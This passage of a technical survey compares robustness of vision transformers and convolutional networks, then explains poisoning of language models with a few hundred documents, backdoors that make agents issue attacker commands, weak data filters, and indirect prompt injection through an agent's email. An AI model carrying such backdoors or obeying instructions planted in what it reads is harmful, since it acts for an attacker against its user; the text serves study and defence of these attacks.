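In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) made one of the early claims that transformers are robust. According to Mondal and Jagtap, Paul and Chen's transformer correctly classified 28.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-A, while a comparable convolutional network classified 6.5% correctly. One explanation is that transformers rely more on an object's overall shape, while convolutional networks rely more on its texture, which noise and blur easily destroy.

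The ImageNet-A test set was especially hard for convolutional networks. Its creators selected real photographs because a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had misclassified them, and other convolutional networks are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Bai and colleagues objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes with different training. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they matched a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar capacity. They trained both with the same settings, the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights) and the same data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as crops and blends). With the transformer's training recipe, the convolutional network withstood attacks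 as well as the transformer did.

The transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual pictures. Bai and colleagues changed parts of the design one at a time and concluded that most of this advantage came from the self-attention architecture. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (2022), Zhou and colleagues made their ResNet-50 much more robust with the modern training recipe, but they also found that a transformer trained the same way outperformed it.

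The transformer's remaining lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shared training recipe came from transformer research. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* reports that the optimizer SGD works better for a convolutional network and Adam works better for a transformer, and that changing only the optimizer changes how well a model handles corrupted images. Training both architectures with the transformer's recipe therefore removes one unfair advantage but may introduce a smaller one.

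The two architectures seem to have different weak points. Mondal and Jagtap describe experiments in which attacks designed for one often failed against the other. They also describe one in which researchers treated each picture as a sum of waves and shifted the waves slightly, which harmed transformers more than ResNets. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are small areas of a picture that the attacker may change completely. ResNet-50 classified 60.85% of the patched pictures correctly, but only 12.49% once the researchers added random black and white pixels. Two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, kept much more of their accuracy. Differences in training could fully explain this, but size can't, since Swin-Tiny is about as large as ResNet-50.

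The case for transformers is therefore fairly good for natural changes and poor for attacks.

### CNS-Bench: adding snow by degrees

Most corruption tests use simple computer effects, and most collections of realistic pictures contain a shift either fully or not at all. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, built a test with realistic shifts of adjustable strength and used it on more than 40 classifiers. They made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching a description appears. The procedure was as follows:

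1. They adjusted the descriptions so that the generator's ordinary pictures looked more like ImageNet photographs.
2. They chose 100 classes and 14 shifts, eight of style and six of weather. For every combination, they trained an adapter, a small set of numbers to add to the generator's weights. The 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU-hours.
3. They multiplied each adapter by a scale $s$ before adding it. At $s=0$ the picture has no snow, and the snow gets heavier as $s$ rises to 2.5.
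4. They switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps. The main shapes form in the earlier steps, so the object stays much the same while its surroundings change.
5. They removed pictures that no longer showed the right object.

The last step can easily distort the results, because a filter that throws out difficult but valid pictures makes every classifier look more robust. Dünkel and colleagues compared each picture with text descriptions and with its unshifted version, and rejected it if at least two of four checks failed. On pictures that people had labelled, this filter caught 88% of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based only on text wrongly rejected 36% of the good ones.

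The final collection has 192,168 pictures, 32,028 at each of six scales. There is some evidence that they resemble real shifts. Training a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of these pictures and ordinary photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by two percentage points.

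Because the shift grows gradually, the researchers can find each picture's failure point, the smallest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s : f(x(s))\ne y\}.$$

Here $x(s)$ is the picture at scale $s$, and $y$ is its correct class. Counting the failure points at each scale shows whether a classifier degrades gradually or suddenly. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many classifiers failed suddenly at a scale of 1.5 with the cartoon style, perhaps because the pictures had begun to look like ImageNet's "comic book" class. With the painting style, DeiT3's failures increased gradually while ConvNeXt's jumped at 1.5.

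DeiT3 is a transformer trained with a modern recipe, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design ideas taken from transformers. The table compares them with three other classifiers trained on the same photographs. VMamba is a state-space model that processes the patches of a picture as sequences. The absolute error includes all mistakes, even those on unaltered pictures, and is again given as a share of AlexNet's.

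| Classifier | Architecture | Relative corruption error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern recipe | 0.610 | 0.396 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional, modern | 0.686 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional, older design | 0.790 | 0.498 |
| ViT | Transformer, plain | 0.926 | 0.569 |

VMamba ranked first because it lost the least accuracy as the shifts grew stronger. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that visual state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. However, ConvNeXt made fewer mistakes overall than DeiT3 but has a worse relative error, because it started with higher accuracy. It classified 93% of the unshifted pictures correctly, compared with 91% for DeiT3, and stayed ahead until the strongest shift, where both classified 79% correctly.

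A ResNet-50 trained on captioned pictures from the internet is a more extreme case. Its relative error of 0.587 is better than ConvNeXt's, but its accuracy was 12 points lower than ConvNeXt's both without a shift (81%) and at the strongest shift (67%).

Comparing ViT with DeiT3 is most useful for the dispute because they have nearly the same architecture. The main difference is the training recipe, which reduced the relative error by 0.316, whereas the gap between DeiT3 and VMamba is only 0.036. A better recipe for any of these models could easily reorder the top three, so VMamba's architecture isn't necessarily the reason it came first.

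*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) also compared models, training them with the same self-supervised method, which learns from pictures without labels, and testing them on several collections of unusual ImageNet pictures. The transformer was the most accurate, followed by Mamba, the type of state-space model on which VMamba is based. This study measured accuracy rather than the loss of accuracy, which could partly explain why the comparisons gave different results.

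How the architectures rank also depends on the strength of the shift. The plain ViT did better than the other architectures under light changes in painting style but worse under strong ones. This reversal is not visible in an average over all strengths.

### Equal averages, different weaknesses

Averaging over different kinds of damage can hide even more. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) compared four models on tokamak data from TokaMark, a public collection of tests. A tokamak is a machine that holds extremely hot gas in a magnetic field for fusion research. Each model received 150 milliseconds of readings from 18 signals and predicted the electric current in the gas 100 milliseconds later. A sudden fall in this current is a sign of a disruption, which can damage the machine.

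Gupta trained a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer, an LSTM and XGBoost on clean data. An LSTM reads a sequence in order and carries a memory forward. XGBoost combines many decision trees, and here it used summary figures such as each signal's average and slope. Gupta then removed readings from the test data by setting them to zero. The robustness score is the error on clean data divided by the error on damaged data, averaged over all the faults. A score of 1 means the faults had no effect.

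| | XGBoost | LSTM | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | 0.841 | 0.808 | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Error on clean data | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.470 | 0.528 |
| Increase with half of all readings lost | 145% | 57% | 85% | 201% |
| Increase with the first 60% of the time lost | −1% | 0% | 53% | 29% |
| Increase with the last 60% of the time lost | 37% | 212% | 205% | 168% |
| Increase with the plasma current signal lost | 73% | 140% | 89% | 28% |

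The transformer and the CNN have almost the same score, but the better choice depends on which fault an engineer expects. When half of the readings disappeared at random, the CNN's error tripled to about 1.59, while the transformer's was about 0.87. The CNN therefore did worse than a model that always predicts the average, which would have an error of 1. However, if the current sensor is the part most likely to fail, the CNN is the better choice.

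The LSTM relied heavily on the latest readings. Its error did not rise when the first 60% of the readings were missing, but more than tripled when the final readings were missing, and sensors are most likely to fail just before a disruption. XGBoost appears much more robust to missing final readings, but Gupta only approximated this fault for XGBoost by altering its summary figures, and calls the resulting estimates conservative.

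Simple repairs to the inputs changed the results as much as the architecture did. When Gupta replaced each missing value with the last valid one, losing values at random barely affected the LSTM or the transformer. A ranking of models tested without this repair may therefore have little relevance to a system that uses it.

Gupta also tested the models as alarms on 50 experiments. The LSTM gave no warning in any of them when the last quarter of the readings was set to zero, but it gave a warning in all 50 when average values replaced the zeros. Since all 50 experiments ended in a disruption, the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that always gave a warning would also have scored 50 out of 50.

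Each model was trained only once, on 200 of the 9,270 available experiments. Another training run could easily change the third decimal of a robustness score, but it is much less likely to reverse a difference as large as the one between 85% and 201%.

### Why weak attacks flatter defences

A gradient attack such as PGD can fail on a vulnerable classifier because the gradient is uninformative, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Some defences make the classifier's output almost flat around each picture, with sudden jumps a little further away. The gradient then gives no useful direction for altering the picture, even though changes that would fool the classifier exist.

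Gradient masking can affect one architecture more than another. Mondal and Jagtap describe a problem in adversarially trained transformers, where some numbers inside self-attention become too small for the computer to represent and the gradient disappears. A simple gradient attack would then make the transformer look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack reduces this problem by running four attacks with fixed settings, so that experimenters can't weaken them by accident. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Square uses no gradients and tries random changes in square areas of the picture. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

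The same paper has a striking example of what a single attack can miss. The researchers tested a ResNet-152 that recognizes faces and has a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data. Its accuracy on 1,024 pictures was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square | 88.8% |
| FAB | 16.9% |
| PGD, either version | 0.9% |
| All four | 0% |

Testing with only the Square attack would have made the network look highly robust. Gradient attacks were stronger in this case, but Square might be the only one that works against gradient masking.

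In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, listed four published defences for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The defended classifiers labelled 89% to 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, but at most 1.35% under AutoAttack, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing.

Developers can design defences that stop a fixed set of four attacks but not others. RobustBench therefore restricts which kinds of model it accepts and invites adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence. Adaptive attacks are also needed to test language-model agents that read hostile instructions.

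### Who leads RobustBench

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the leaders as of July 2026, when the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024:

| Pictures and limit | Leading architecture | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, convolutional | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, convolutional | 75.13% | 44.78% |
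| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | Swin-L, transformer | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about nine points since late 2020, when it was 65.87%. The leading classifier still misclassifies a quarter of these small images under attack.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each ImageNet entry with a model of the same architecture without adversarial training. The robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. If attacks are rare, the defence could cause more mistakes than it prevents.

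Convolutional networks lead on the small pictures and a transformer leads on ImageNet, so the leaderboard doesn't favour one architecture throughout. Developers choose their own training methods, and an architecture may lead partly because more people have worked on it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four adversarially trained models on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures:

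| Model | Weights | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The transformer ViT-B/16 was much more robust than ResNet-101, but architecture may not be the reason. The ViT has almost twice as many weights, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule with a different optimizer and less augmentation. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are almost the same size and had similar training, and the gap between them is only 2.2 points, or 22 pictures. With one trained model of each kind, a gap that small could come from chance differences in training.

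The choice of attack also affects the comparison. PGD overestimated ResNet-101's robustness by 4.3 points and Swin-L's by 1.6. ResNet-101 was 5.7 points behind the ViT under PGD and 7.5 points behind under AutoAttack.

Singh, Croce and Hein took a more controlled approach, developing one adversarial training scheme that works for several architectures. They also replaced the transformer's first step, which cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. This made the models more robust to kinds of change that were absent from their training. The best design may well combine the two architectures, so comparing pure types is less informative.

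A high position on the leaderboard is also weak evidence of how a model handles larger changes. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model agreed with people about half the time. The design guaranteed an average of half, since every choice matched exactly one of the two models. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

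### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size will alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

One type of certificate depends on the Lipschitz constant, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes as a measure of a network's worst-case sensitivity to small changes in its input. Suppose the top score leads the next one by 2, and a change to the input can reduce that lead by at most 10 times the change's length. Then no change shorter than 0.2 can alter the answer. For large networks, the provable limit on sensitivity is often so loose that the guarantee covers only very small changes.

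Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Cohen and colleagues published the best-known version in 2019, and RobustBench cites their work as an example of a provable guarantee. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, the result cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is shorter than

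$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of an alteration is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. In the worst case, all the other answers are identical, so $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula becomes $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

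Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "cat" for at least 90% of noisy copies. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28,

$$R=0.5\times1.28=0.64.$$

If $p_A$ were 99%, the radius would be 1.16.

The program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies give the answer "cat", the true share of other answers could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The program can use 99.7% for $p_A$, which gives a radius of 1.37. More copies would allow a larger radius, but each copy requires another run of the network.

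A radius of 0.64 is much smaller than the changes made in the usual ImageNet attacks. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 4/255 gives an alteration with a length of about 6.1. An alteration of length 0.64, spread evenly over the image, changes each number by less than half a brightness step. The certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, such as a change of 0.6 to a single value.

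Stronger noise can extend the certified radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs, so accuracy falls. Certificates are useful for comparing architectures mainly because a weak attack can't inflate the result. A low certified score may still underestimate a model's robustness, because the true safe distance can be longer than the method can prove.

### Controls for comparing architectures

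A fair comparison has to hold several things equal besides the test pictures:

| Control | How to apply it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Use the same pictures for every model, including any pre-training |
| Recipe | Match the length of training, augmentation and adversarial examples, and tune each optimizer equally |
| Size | Match the number of weights and the amount of computation |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Match it where possible, and report both the loss of accuracy and the accuracy that remains |
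| Attack strength | Use the same ε and several kinds of attack, and add adaptive attacks on each model |

On CNS-Bench, pre-training the plain ViT on a larger labelled dataset reduced its relative corruption error from 0.926 to 0.722. Among DeiT3 models, the error was 0.747 for the small version and 0.574 for the large one, the same as VMamba's. Dünkel and colleagues found that the improvement with size came from higher accuracy on unshifted images, and that extra weights gave no further benefit once they adjusted for that accuracy.

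The training recipe is the hardest factor to control when comparing architectures. A shared recipe may suit one architecture better, but if each uses its own best recipe, the experiment compares combinations of architecture and recipe. Researchers can address this by training each architecture with both recipes. If the transformer does better with both, the architecture is a plausible cause. If the result depends on the recipe, a general claim that one architecture is better would be wrong.

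Each combination also needs several training runs with different random starting weights. Suppose robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run of each architecture, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points, so the 2.2-point gap between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L could be due to chance. With five runs of each, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, and a gap of that size would be unlikely to be due to chance.

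## Language models trained on a few hundred poisoned documents

Poisoning attacks target a model's training data, whereas attacks that alter a picture target a classifier already in use. Language models are exposed to poisoning because developers train them on text from public websites, where almost anyone can publish. The attacker often wants to plant a backdoor, a behavior set off by a trigger in the input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

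Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For the simplest attack, 0.001% was enough. Larger models train on more text, so they would be harder to poison if the required percentage stayed the same.

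In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption. They found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested.

### Seventy-two models and a harmless backdoor

The team trained transformers with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they trained separate models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents inserted at random points in training. They used three random seeds for each setup, for 72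 models in all.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. According to Anthropic, the team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without training the model further, which is not possible for many other backdoors.

To score an attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. If the model gave the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the perplexity is

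$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity is 50 for a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/50, and it is higher for random tokens than for fluent text. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 the attack failed at every size.

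### A fixed number instead of a fixed percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text. If this percentage were what mattered, larger models would have needed many more documents:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
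| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

Yet 250 documents were enough for the largest model too. With the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000.

The required number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250, so the experiment doesn't show that it is exactly constant. It could have more than doubled between the smallest and largest models, but there is no sign of such an increase. With 250 documents, the smallest model was the last to learn the backdoor, about three quarters of the way through training.

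In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean text, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have hidden the effect of diluting the poisoned documents. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate the effects of model size and dilution. In models of the same size, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, even with four times as much clean text.

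A plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Adding clean text lowers the poisoned share of the training data, but nearly all the documents that contain the trigger are still poisoned. Training therefore includes few examples that contradict what the model has learned about the trigger.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples.

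Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor on their own but reliably created one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples trained the model to limit the unusual behaviour to inputs containing the trigger.

A fixed number of poisoned documents still does less damage to a model's general quality when the training set is larger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoning raised perplexity on clean text roughly in proportion to a power of the poisoned share of the training data.

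### What later clean training removes

When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, but the team had only three cases to compare, so they drew no general rule. In a separate test, they put poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on up to 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

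Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. However, the researchers knew what the backdoor did, which a developer usually wouldn't.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic training of the model as an assistant. They also left open whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours.

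### Harder behaviours in 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but found a much higher threshold. They varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights. The backdoor made an agent take an extra, hidden action. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000.

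Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The backdoor was less well hidden when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, because most of the backdoored models then took the hidden action fairly often even without the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the figure of 250 in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With 250 poisoned documents, it failed completely in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights.

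These documents were much shorter than those in the 2025 study. Based on the percentages that Hu and colleagues give, 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, the largest model produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts for only 1.4% of prompts.

Some of their other runs fit neither a fixed number nor a fixed percentage:

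| Weights | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results would be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, whereas the smallest model would be the most affected if only their share of the training data mattered. But each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs at a higher poisoning rate varied widely, so these three results are not enough to tell which is true.

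With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the larger models were more vulnerable. For a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. In a single attempt, the largest model produced the command 50.9% of the time. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so dilution didn't cause the difference. Training on clean data hardly affected the backdoor in the largest model, where the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of that training and 92.7% after the last.

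Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend with a poison that made a model favour one company over another without needing a trigger. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights but less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. Clean training therefore can't be relied on to remove every kind of poison, and its effect on one kind is weak evidence of its effect on another.

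Souly and colleagues trained only dense transformers from scratch, and Pallakonda, Hu and Graf also used dense transformers in their 2026 experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the 250-document result doesn't prove that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The experiments also don't show whether a state-space model would be more or less resistant than a dense transformer.

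### How many bad values an average can absorb

Statisticians measure how much bad input a calculation can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that somebody must corrupt to push the result as far as they like.

The numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a median, or middle value, of 4. If the 6 becomes 1,000,006, the mean jumps to 200,004, but the median is still 4. Corrupting two of the five numbers can move the median no lower than 2 and no higher than 6, while corrupting three can move it anywhere. The breakdown point is the share of values that must be corrupted to move a statistic arbitrarily far. In a long list, it is close to zero for the mean and close to 50% for the median.

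A limited error can still do harm. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three correct gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two faulty ones, −4 and −2. The correct gradients have a mean of 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so an update based on the median would go in the wrong direction.

The example matters for training because large runs combine gradients from many workers, usually by taking the mean. One of these workers might be a GPU that miscalculates or a computer that an attacker controls. Engineers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, and they use the same term for faulty members of a group that exchanges messages.

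In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no weighted sum of the gradients can tolerate even one Byzantine worker, which may send any gradient it chooses. For example, if five gradients are averaged and the four honest ones add up to $S$, a fifth worker that knows $S$ can make the mean equal any value $U$ by sending $5U-S$.

Their alternative, Krum, selects one gradient that lies close to many others. With $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are faulty, it works as follows:

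1. For each gradient, calculate the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. Add up the distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
3. Update the model with the gradient that has the smallest total.

Suppose five workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 100, and at most one is faulty. For each value, Krum adds up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The total for 1.0 is the smallest, at $0.1^2+0.2^2=0.05$, so Krum chooses 1.0, whereas the mean of the five values is 20.9.

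The original method requires

$$f<\frac{n-2}{2}.$$

Faulty workers can't win just by all sending the same value, because each total must also include distances to honest workers. Krum could tolerate two faulty copies among the eight copies of the model in Meta's Llama 3 run. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that works when fewer than half the workers are faulty, which would allow three.

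To provide this protection, Krum has to compare every pair of gradients and discard the useful information in all but one of them. A version called Multi-Krum keeps several of the best-placed gradients and averages them.

### Honest workers with different data

Krum works best when honest workers send similar gradients. That is realistic in a data centre, where each worker gets a random sample of the same data, but less so when the workers are hospitals or phones with their own data.

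Suppose four honest workers send 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6, and a faulty one sends −0.5. Krum easily rejects the faulty value. Now suppose the honest workers have very different data and send −2, 1, 4 and 7. Their mean is still 2.5, but the results change:

| Gradient | Two nearest neighbours | Krum's total |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.5 and 1 | 11.25 |
| **−0.5 (faulty)** | −2 and 1 | **4.5** |
| 1 | −0.5 and 4 | 11.25 |
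| 4 | 1 and 7 | 18 |
| 7 | 4 and 1 | 45 |

Krum selects the faulty gradient, which points away from the honest mean, because the honest values are so far apart that the faulty one can fall between two of them and look typical. Even without an attack, Krum would tend to ignore the worker that sent 7, although the model might need that worker's unusual data.

The mathematical guarantee weakens in the same way. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that for a variant of Krum, the squared error is at most

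$$6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own mean. With 11 workers, this factor is 6.7 for one faulty worker and 36 for five. If the honest gradients are identical, the error is zero. If they are widely spread, the guarantee allows a large error.

### Why this doesn't protect against poisoned web pages

Krum tolerates faults in nearly half of the workers that calculate gradients, but this doesn't mean it can tolerate 250 poisoned documents. During training, the documents are scattered at random among the workers, and each worker correctly calculates a gradient from the text it receives. There may be no faulty worker to reject, or, over time, nearly all of the workers may have processed some poisoned text.

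Treating each document as a separate worker wouldn't solve the problem. Web pages differ from one another far more than random samples of the same data do, so rejecting unusual gradients would also remove rare languages and specialist subjects. The guarantee is also about the average gradient, but a backdoor needs to change the model's behaviour only on the few inputs that contain the trigger.

The web also has no reliable value for $f$, because one person or organization can publish under many names. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites with millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding material from the network in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data.

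### What data filters catch

A filter could stop a small attack without finding every poisoned document. Removing 60% of the 250 documents in the 2025 study would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 and still get 250 through.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison in public comments would pass through an open data pipeline. They inserted the comments into saved copies of web pages rather than on live sites. Of the pages, 3.4% had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. This supports Anthropic's view that getting text into the data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than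 the number of documents needed.

However, pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters did little to detect the poison. Rewriting the text with a language model was more selective. It removed the signal from gibberish poison, the kind in the 2025 study, but preserved about two thirds of false claims.

Filters that look for strange text can miss all or nearly all poisoned examples when the poison is fluent. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter caught between 0% and 2.8% of poisoned examples while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. Flagging 5% of examples at random would have caught more, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several other filters, including a language model as judge, on 100 poisoned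 examples among 5,040 clean ones, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

A language model did somewhat better in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples it rated most suspicious were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three it rated most suspicious was. These counts are small, and even 3.1% is nearly 20,000 times the 0.00016% that was enough to poison the largest model in the 2025 study.

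A more basic weakness of judging examples one at a time is that the effect of a poisoned example can depend on the clean examples around it, as Clarke and colleagues found. Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from, for example by filtering comments separately from the main page or comparing copies of a page saved at different times. They did not measure how much poison these steps would remove.

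## Agents that read hostile instructions: the AgentDojo tests

An attacker who can't add documents to a model's training data may still be able to give the trained model text to read. An email agent, for example, reads whatever strangers send to its user. If a message contains instructions and the agent follows them, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection.

The weakness arises because the surrounding program joins the user's request, the tool descriptions and everything the tools return into a single stream of tokens. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) compares this to SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes it. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", knows of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions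 in one part of the stream and treat those in another part as data.

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The email contains the address, but also a prankster's instruction for any AI assistant to add a pizza lunch to the calendar.

1. The program gives the model Alice's request and a list of tools for reading email, sending email and adding calendar entries.
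2. The model asks for the latest email. The program fetches it and adds its text, including the prankster's line, to the stream.
3. The model writes its next step. This may be a request to send the reminder, or a request to add the lunch first.
4. The program carries out either request, because both have the right format and it doesn't know whose words led to them.

The attacker could instead use the line to claim that Bob now uses Carol's address. The agent would then do only what Alice asked for, but it would send the reminder to the wrong person. An agent with payment tools could be tricked in the same way into paying a stranger.

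### AgentDojo's tasks and three measures

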